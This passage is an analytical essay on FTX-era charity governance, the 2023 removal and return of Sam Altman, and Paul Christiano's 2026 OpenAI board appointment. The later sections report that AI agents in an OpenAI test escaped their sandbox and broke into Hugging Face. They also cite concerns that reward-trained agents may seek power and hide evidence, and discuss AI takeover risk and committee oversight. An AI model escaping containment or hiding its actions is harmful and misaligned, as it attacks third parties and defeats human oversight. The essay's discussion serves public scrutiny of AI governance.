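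Even without suspecting fraud, grantees could also have seen that the money might stop. Alameda's assets were mostly in cryptocurrency. According to Parker, they were worth over $40 billion after debts in late 2021, but about $10 billion by June 2022. Outsiders couldn't see those figures, but they could see cryptocurrency prices falling. A prudent charity could have limited how much of its budget came from any one donor, spent only money that had arrived, and kept a reserve in case it had to repay some.

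Effective Ventures did much less than this. Some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent, which Robinson calls "a clear mistake". The charities had a combined budget of over $100 million, but in mid-2022 they had only one in-house lawyer, who had recently started. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, found in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) that the British charity had financial policies but didn't follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. These would have been failures of process even if FTX had been honest.

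The British charity also differed from most grantees because some of its board already had some of the relevant information. Its trustees included Beckstead, who was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, who was also an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that these dual roles made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. Until October 2022 the charity didn't require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the other trustees for moving quickly after the collapse. It didn't say in its report whether the rest of the board had heard about the 2018 dispute before the charity took FTX's money.

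For most grantees, accepting a grant was reasonable. FTX looked successful, the work seemed valuable, and a refusal would mostly have sent the money to another applicant. Grantees who later returned the money weren't necessarily admitting fault. Like Williams's lorry driver, they could have done nothing wrong and still felt they owed something to the people harmed.

### Running the fund and vouching for its donor

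The team that ran the fund had a stronger duty to ask about the money, because other people were relying on its promises. It could have asked Bankman-Fried to transfer a year's budget before it announced any grants, or told applicants that payment depended on FTX staying in business. An early transfer would have protected grantees against the more ordinary risk that a cryptocurrency company would run short of cash, though it might not have protected them in the bankruptcy, since the estate could have claimed that money too. The public doesn't know whether the team asked for anything like this.

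If TIME's account is right, Beckstead took charge of the fund after hearing serious doubts about the donor's honesty. Taking the job could still be defensible, because someone has to decide where the donations go, and a thoughtful philosopher may do it better than the alternatives. But he would have had more reason than most people to insist on safeguards. His colleagues may have heard nothing about the dispute, so the criticism doesn't automatically apply to them.

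Vouching for Bankman-Fried was the hardest of these decisions to justify. In a 2022 interview MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". That year he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and said Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-term future.

MacAskill was asked about trust but replied by describing Bankman-Fried's goals. He could sincerely have believed that Bankman-Fried wanted to help humanity, but the executives who left Alameda had complained about Bankman-Fried's honesty, not his aims. MacAskill could have made the introduction without vouching for him, or mentioned that former colleagues had accused him of lying. Either would have risked little except perhaps some of the donor's goodwill. Vouching for someone also puts other people at risk, while accepting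 a grant mostly risks the grantee's own plans.

FTX's success may have made the old warnings seem mistaken. By 2022 Bankman-Fried had built one of the world's largest exchanges and attracted famous investors, which seemed inconsistent with his former colleagues' description of a negligent manager. If so, this was outcome bias in his favour. The success was some evidence that he was good at business, but almost none that he was honest, because an undiscovered fraud can grow as fast as an honest company. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

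### The Effective Ventures investigation

After the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud.

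Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this in a public statement. He pointed out that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had pleaded guilty and testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew about the crimes. Their testimony strongly supports the finding, since they were cooperating with prosecutors and had no obvious reason to protect a charity.

But the finding doesn't answer TIME's claim that the movement's leaders had heard Bankman-Fried was dishonest and had gone on supporting him. TIME never claimed that they knew about a crime. Effective Ventures acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern", but published no further details, saying that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privileges. So the public still doesn't know from the investigation what the two trustees heard in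 2018 and 2019, or how they weighed it.

Robinson doubts that a second, public inquiry would help. The people who know most have legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and an investigator who promised them anonymity would produce findings that nobody could check. Sceptics wouldn't trust an insider to run it, and he thinks an outsider might misread the community. These are good reasons not to attempt a complete history, but weaker reasons to leave narrow questions unanswered, such as whether the board discussed the 2018 warnings before accepting FTX's money. The trustees could answer that themselves. Robinson says Effective Ventures' communications policy no longer stops anyone from sharing relevant information, and several prominent members of the movement have published their own reflections.

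### The Anthropic windfall

In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold FTX's shares in Anthropic for about $1.336 billion, 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. Molly White notes in her newsletter that the investment substantially helped repay FTX's customers. The profit of roughly $836 million was about a tenth of what they had lost.

The shares have since become worth far more. Huxiu put their value at over $30 billion in November 2026, based on the price range for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the buyers had bought them at "firesale prices". *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a much larger figure, $117.6 billion, by applying FTX's 7.84% stake in 2024 to a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. That overstates what the estate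 gave up, because Anthropic has since issued more shares, so the same holding is now a smaller percentage of the company.

The estate had reason to sell its stake in Anthropic because its job was to return money to people who had been waiting since 2022, not to keep over a billion dollars in one young company. The sale valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Whether that price was too low depends on what other buyers would have paid in 2024, and the 2026 price is weak evidence of that.

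On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that his investments were sound and that customers and investors would eventually have got their money back. Parker rejected this because FTX's customers "were defrauded as soon as" Bankman-Fried transferred their money, however strongly he believed he could return it. By Wittlin's test, the success of his investments may be slight evidence that he believed he could. But he had taken the money without permission, lied about it, and exposed customers to a risk they never agreed to. The trial judge likewise gave him no credit at sentencing for money that victims might recover. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the week the appeal court ruled, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

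The timing of the collapse also affects how people see those who trusted Bankman-Fried. Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion in October 2022. If customers had kept their deposits at FTX for a few more years, the Anthropic shares alone might have covered that debt, and the theft might never have come to light. MacAskill's answer to Musk would then look like good judgment, even though he would have known the same things when he gave it.

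## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Some leaders of effective altruism heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and kept supporting him. A year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's directors heard from senior colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was dishonest, and they dismissed him. Unlike Bankman-Fried, Altman was not accused of stealing. He got his job back within five days. A board can have good reasons to dismiss someone and still do it badly, even though Altman's return makes his dismissal look like an obvious mistake.

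### From the memo to the reinstatement

OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole organisation, including the company that had taken investors' money since 2019. By autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, who held no equity. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

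In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath about the removal, and the forum post *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He took his concerns to the three independent directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, which alleged on its first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

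*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman on 16 November. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Murati would take over temporarily. The announcement gave no examples. Brockman lost his seat on the board and resigned as president.

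Over the weekend the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire the entire staff to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

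### Whose decision it was, and how much safety mattered

The removal bears on the AI safety community partly because of who sat on the board. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant had given it a board seat until 2021. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that the directors had also discussed adding Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra or another safety researcher to the board. But D'Angelo ran a software company and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. There is no sign that any funder or safety group told the four directors how to vote.

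When one of OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever, she hinted that Toner was also loyal to Anthropic. She had him confirm that Toner was linked to Anthropic's founders through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky. He recalled that the weekend after the removal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner replied that she hadn't arranged the call with Anthropic, and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. The talks started after the removal and ended very quickly, so they are weak evidence of why the directors removed Altman.

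Toner said in December 2023 that the decision was about trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI*. Murati called her own complaints "completely management related". Yet when a lawyer took McCauley through six incidents, she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman was slow to add an AI safety expert to the board.
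- He said that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He didn't disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a review by the joint safety board.
- He didn't tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misrepresented OpenAI's legal department as having said that a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety review.

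Four of the six concern safety arrangements. This fits what Toner said if the directors did not think any particular model was dangerous but doubted that Altman would tell them whether the safety checks had been done. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Safety was therefore mainly a reason for the directors to take dishonesty more seriously than an ordinary company's board might, rather than a separate charge against Altman.

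### What the trial and the review can settle

Much of this evidence became public because Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for two hours and rejected his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because he had missed a three-year deadline (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026; Gulf News, *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Even a ruling on the merits of Musk's claims would not have decided whether the board should have dismissed Altman.

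The testimony bears on it, but the witnesses weren't neutral. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, and his lawyers used the former directors' evidence to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had started her own AI company. All of them were recalling events from more than a year earlier, and they knew the outcome. Documents from the time are safer evidence, such as a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman, in which she described "constant panic" and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

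The law firm WilmerHale had investigated much sooner. Between December 2023 and March 2024 it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI released, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown of trust had led to the removal, which did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances;
- the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal";
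- they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
- they had expected to ease management problems and had not foreseen that they would destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only this summary of the report (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)). The committee that commissioned the review consisted of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. The reviewers criticised the old board's methods but accepted that it had acted in good faith, which makes their findings more credible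 than a simple vindication of Altman would have been.

### Whether there were grounds

The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" leaves open whether the directors had adequate reasons to remove him, which were all they needed. Very little short of a crime forces a board to dismiss its chief executive.

Some of the directors' reasons rested on first-hand knowledge. McCauley knew whether she had said that Toner should leave. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about this. Her testimony calls for caution because she has four children with Musk, but it matches Toner's account. The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment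 fund, though he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI. They found out only because people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and he emailed to check.

Sutskever's memo was weaker evidence. In it he claimed that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it, or spoke to the head lawyer, Jason Kwon, about the GPT-4 Turbo incident. He admitted under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety review. When asked why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to some of them, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

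Toner's argument was that the incidents had to be considered together. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single case. A simple calculation shows why a pattern can matter more than its parts. Suppose each incident is twice as likely with a deceptive chief executive as with a merely disorganised one. Starting from even odds, six independent incidents make the odds of deception

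2⁶ = 64 to 1,

or about 98%. Discarding half of them as hearsay still leaves 8 to 1, or 89%. These figures are too high, though, if someone picked the incidents to make a case, and Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year. A memo like his would leave out the occasions when Altman was candid.

Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati's testimony makes this harder to accept, because she wanted him to stay. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been honest with her by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to a reporter quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also said the problems continued after he returned. This is fair evidence about the original decision, because lasting problems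 are more likely if the complaints were accurate than if a few executives had exaggerated a bad month.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, assumed their version of the facts was true when he gave his opinion. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right to judge the chief executive's conduct separately from the outcome of the release.

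The directors had grounds to act because, even without the memo, they knew enough first-hand to justify serious concern about a chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

### Whether removal was the right remedy

Before removing Altman, the directors had spent months on a milder step, trying to add new board members, including a safety expert. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock. He generally proposed people with more commercial backgrounds.

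They also had reason to think they might soon lose their chance to act. In April 2023 Altman had told the board that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest, although by Toner's account D'Angelo's business was within the rules the directors had agreed. In October Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave. If she had gone, the majority against Altman would have been three to two, and one more departure or change of mind would have ended it.

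Still, four votes gave the directors alternatives to dismissing Altman. They could have put him on leave while an outside firm investigated; WilmerHale's later investigation took only three months. Once Sutskever was on their side, they could presumably also have appointed new directors first and let a larger board decide. Either plan would have given Altman time to organise resistance, but he organised it in a weekend anyway. The directors could also have tried to negotiate his exit. On the Sunday night Altman texted Murati that he was "willing to just walk away if that helps", but he was also working to return, so the text is weak evidence that he would have left quietly if asked.

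Putting Altman on leave and opening an inquiry seems the better choice given what the directors knew at the time, mainly because so much of the memo was unchecked. Dismissing him immediately was defensible only if they were confident that he would use any delay to break up their majority. They had some evidence that he would, but the public record doesn't show how carefully they compared the options.

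### Execution and the staff revolt

Almost nobody defends how the directors carried out the removal. In their announcement, they described a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever later testified that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced. They also expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati and predicted a "seamless transition", but replaced her within two days.

Murati was central to the failure. She had supplied much of the evidence, but she never agreed to defend the decision in public. Toner testified that Murati told the directors she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" what they had done. Field reports that Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" and thought she was waiting to see who would win, without realising that her own choice could decide it. Murati complained that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".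 Both have a point, but the directors chose when to act, and they should have secured Murati's support first or picked another interim chief executive.

The directors could also have explained themselves. Publishing Murati's screenshots might have exposed her, and the directors may have worried about lawsuits. But they could have described the start-up fund and the lack of notice about ChatGPT without relying on a confidential source. A short account of those two episodes would have given employees something to weigh against Altman's popularity. McCauley said that she and others heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to describe an "evil coup", and the directors said almost nothing in reply.

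Sutskever hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He and the others had enough information to expect otherwise. During the crisis Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, excluding Sutskever's. Divided equally among 770 people, that is

$25 billion / 770 ≈ $32 million each.

The real holdings were surely very unequal, but most employees had a lot to lose if the company collapsed, while the independent directors had no shares. Microsoft also had rights to nearly all of OpenAI's technology, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in Heath's article, so it could offer the staff somewhere to continue the same work. A careful director could have predicted that many employees would side with Altman and that Microsoft might help, though nobody could have predicted that more than 90% of employees would sign a letter.

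The directors had told almost nobody what they were planning, so the fact that no outsider warned them of a revolt doesn't excuse them. Asking even one experienced adviser how the staff and Microsoft would react might have alerted them to the risk.

The letter is also an imperfect measure of what employees thought of Altman. Toner said that people with terrible experiences of him were afraid to speak out in case he stayed in power, according to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*. Once his return looked likely, signing was the safe choice even for someone who agreed with the board.

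### What the reversal proves

By Wittlin's test, Altman's return is evidence that he did nothing to deserve dismissal only if he was more likely to return in that case than if he had misled the board. Employees with valuable shares and no explanation for the removal would probably have revolted either way. Sutskever signed their letter, but he testified that he withdrew his support for the removal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", not because he had decided that Altman was honest. Altman's return is much better evidence that the board carried out the removal poorly, since a well-prepared board would have been less likely to lose.

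Murati also said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This was probably true by the Monday, but the danger came largely from employees threatening to leave, and hers was the first name on their letter. Her testimony doesn't show that OpenAI needed Altman to run it, because the company might have survived if its senior staff had accepted a replacement.

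Executives told the directors that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. In principle she could be right, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have done much the same research without a nonprofit board overseeing them. That gave the directors a strong reason to agree to Altman's return, whatever he had done.

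The opposing argument is that a board that can't remove its chief executive has already lost control of him, so the directors gave up little by trying. Zilis took a similar lesson from the crisis. She recalled Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying that his company was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean that Microsoft had complete control. And if Altman was about to push Toner out, waiting would have left the directors with a majority of only one.

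This argument is too strong, because one badly prepared attempt doesn't show that every attempt would have failed. With Murati's public backing, a published explanation and some notice to Microsoft, the directors might have won. They also lost something by failing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The attempt also showed how much power the staff and Microsoft had, which would make a later board more reluctant to try again.

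### What the directors say now, and how opinion changed

Sutskever has been the most specific about what went wrong. Besides calling the process rushed, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand reports should lead to further investigation. He has also said he regrets his part in the removal. Toner and McCauley have mostly defended the decision. In March 2024 they said that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). That May, BGR summed up their position in the headline *Ex-OpenAI board members have no regrets* (2024). D'Angelo was still a director when the new board declared its full confidence in Altman.

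Early judgments of the board were harsh. Three days into the crisis, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the board had "effectively ended OpenAI as we know it", though it also asked whether the directors had a point. Fortune (2024) recalled that the lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs". A commenter under the forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* accepted that the directors had a reason strong enough to persuade Sutskever, but thought they had lost their legitimacy, and then everything else, by acting without foresight or communication.

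Opinion became more favourable to the directors as their reasons came out. In March, Isaac (2024) reported that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board before the removal, even though she later signed the letter. In May, Toner described the start-up fund and the ChatGPT launch in a podcast interview. Taylor replied that OpenAI was disappointed that she had returned to the subject. Witnesses at the trial later repeated most of her claims under oath, but the trial also revealed that little of the memo had been checked.

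Outcome bias can't explain this change of opinion, because the outcome stayed the same. Altman was as firmly in charge in May 2024 as he had been six months earlier. People had learned what the directors knew when they voted, much of which the directors could have told them on the first day.

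## Paul Christiano's 2026 appointment to OpenAI's nonprofit board

On 9 September 2026, almost three years after the board's attempt to remove Altman, OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano as a director. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop RLHF there. Nobody knows yet whether his appointment will make OpenAI safer. Observers can therefore judge his choice to join on roughly the information he had, and write down in advance what should later count for or against it.

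When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board as a nonvoting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to stay out of all matters there that concern OpenAI, and out of all model evaluations. This is a drawback of taking the seat, because the government loses an experienced evaluator while models are improving quickly.

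### Why he joined

Christiano wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI might be able to do all AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then make the AI better at research, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Developers were also training AI agents to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they had done.

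Christiano didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But he thought developers could do a lot without waiting for governments, including slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risk. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

In a footnote, he put the risk of that loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. A steady 4% a year would give

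1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

over three years, so he expected the danger to grow.

These figures show why the eventual result will say little about his choice. Suppose an excellent director would cut the first year's risk from 4% to 3%, and an ordinary one would leave it unchanged. A year without catastrophe is then 97% likely with the excellent director and 96% likely with the ordinary one. Someone who began with even odds on which kind Christiano was should, after a quiet year, put the chance that he was excellent at

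0.97 / (0.97 + 0.96) ≈ 50.3%.

Even a catastrophe would lower it only to 43%.

By November he sounded more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he said that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His September estimate of 4% is consistent with that phrase, since it is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. But he had also seen new evidence. According to Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. The September estimate is therefore the right one for judging why he joined.

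### What the committee can do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure only after it made commitments to them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the commitments to California, and Delaware News (2025) summarises those to Delaware. Under both agreements, the committee can oversee how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

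The committee has used these powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened.

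A power to halt releases may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models did this damage before OpenAI released them. The committee's authority over development may extend to such tests, but OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff.

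It is also unclear whether the committee would stop a product that investors were counting on. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who works on the campaign, discussed whether it will use its "teeth" in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview. The 2023 board had clear authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make its decision last. Delaying one model should provoke less resistance than dismissing a chief executive, and Kolter's two delays apparently went through quietly. But OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would make a long delay more expensive.

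### Objections to the appointment

Richard Ngo, who has also worked at OpenAI, responded by resigning from Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, because he considered Christiano's worldview the biggest influence on its strategy. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He thought AGI companies had captured much of the AI safety community over the past decade, and that preventing this required people to speak honestly about what the companies were doing. He thought Christiano had in effect committed himself not to do so. Someone else doubted that Christiano had so much influence on Constellation, since he seemed to have largely stopped taking part in the community's discussions when he joined the government.

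Ngo's objection would apply to almost any safety researcher who joined OpenAI, so we can learn little from it about this appointment. But it includes a testable prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. In November Christiano told Patel that the industry's governance was probably too immature to detect when things were starting to go wrong. He also said, according to Constantin, that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could prevent theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, noted that he had given three lectures with the same message.

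This is much more candid than one would expect from Ngo's argument. However, Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and mostly about the whole industry, which is easier than criticising a decision his fellow directors have just made. Readers of his September statement also understood that he had worded it more mildly because he was now a director, though one still found it stark by his earlier standards.

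Other critics asked about the non-disparagement agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He hadn't mentioned it publicly until someone raised it after the appointment. By one account, the standard agreement was secret, and former employees who revealed it could lose the value of their OpenAI shares. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disputed that account of its legal and practical effects. He said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and holds none now.

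Christiano's long silence is some evidence that he might not speak out as a director, but it isn't strong evidence, because an agreement about a former employer is different from a duty to oversee a company. One person who considers all technical work at OpenAI unethical found his explanation fairly reasonable and the board role defensible, and trusted him to leave and say why if it went badly.

Another defence was that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and accept a quieter public voice, while others stay independent. This division of labour is sensible, but defending it means conceding part of Ngo's point. When directors speak less in public, outsiders also find it harder to tell whether they are arguing forcefully in private or have stopped arguing.

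### How the seat differs from the one in 2017

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI also put a safety-minded director on the board, but on quite different terms.

| | Karnofsky, 2017 | Christiano, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money given | $30 million from his organisation | No accompanying grant announced |
| Legal powers | A vote on the board that governed all of OpenAI | A vote on the foundation's board and a place on a committee that can halt releases, but no vote on the company's board |
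| Independence | Engaged to the sister of a senior OpenAI researcher, and shared a house with two | Former employee with no equity, and one of two directors who don't also sit on the company's board |
| Public candour | Disclosed his ties, but Open Philanthropy published no review of the partnership | Published his reasons and risk estimates, and has called for developers to pause some work |

The 2026 seat looks better on money and candour. It is probably better on legal powers too, because the committee's authority comes from an agreement with state officials rather than a deal with a funder. The improvement in independence is smaller, because most of Christiano's colleagues have divided duties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, nine of whom also serve on the company's. It also reports that Altman and Adam D'Angelo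 hold shares in the chip company Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

Hoffman's 2017 warning about endorsement still applies. OpenAI didn't need Christiano's money, but it gained his expertise and reputation. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, but someone deciding whether to work there may notice the appointment without ever reading his statement. *OpenAI Report Card* said the timing, soon after the Hugging Face incident, looked like public relations.

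The agreement also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, so if Christiano had refused, OpenAI would have had to find someone else. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano could probably do more good in the seat than the person who would otherwise have filled it, unless OpenAI would have found another safety expert.

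Christiano's decision to accept was reasonable given the information available in September. The committee had real powers and had used them, and the seat did not require him to fund OpenAI or build its models. The weakest part of his public case is that he named no conditions under which he would resign. In 2017, Open Philanthropy at least chose its review questions in advance.

### The October dismissals

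About three weeks after Christiano joined the board, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

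OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had received access to the email for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

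On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied leaking a story about a new technique that might make models harder to monitor. They said staff had been writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

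The dismissals are weak evidence about whether Christiano chose well. He had barely started, a single director doesn't control personnel decisions, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it couldn't publish. How the committee handles the complaint is better evidence, because it can read confidential records and part of the dispute should be easy to check. Balesni says he discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives, so the committee can ask them directly. Sutskever did not do this with the people named in his 2023 memo.

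Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A statement from the committee wouldn't be fully independent, but it would at least come from people with a duty to put the mission first.

### How to grade the choice later

Critics of OpenAI have already tried writing criteria in advance. Not For Private Gain's *november update*, published soon after the restructuring, listed five indicators to watch over the following year. One was whether the committee would get staff and resources, so the 2026 finding that it had no visible staff concerned a criterion chosen before the outcome was known.

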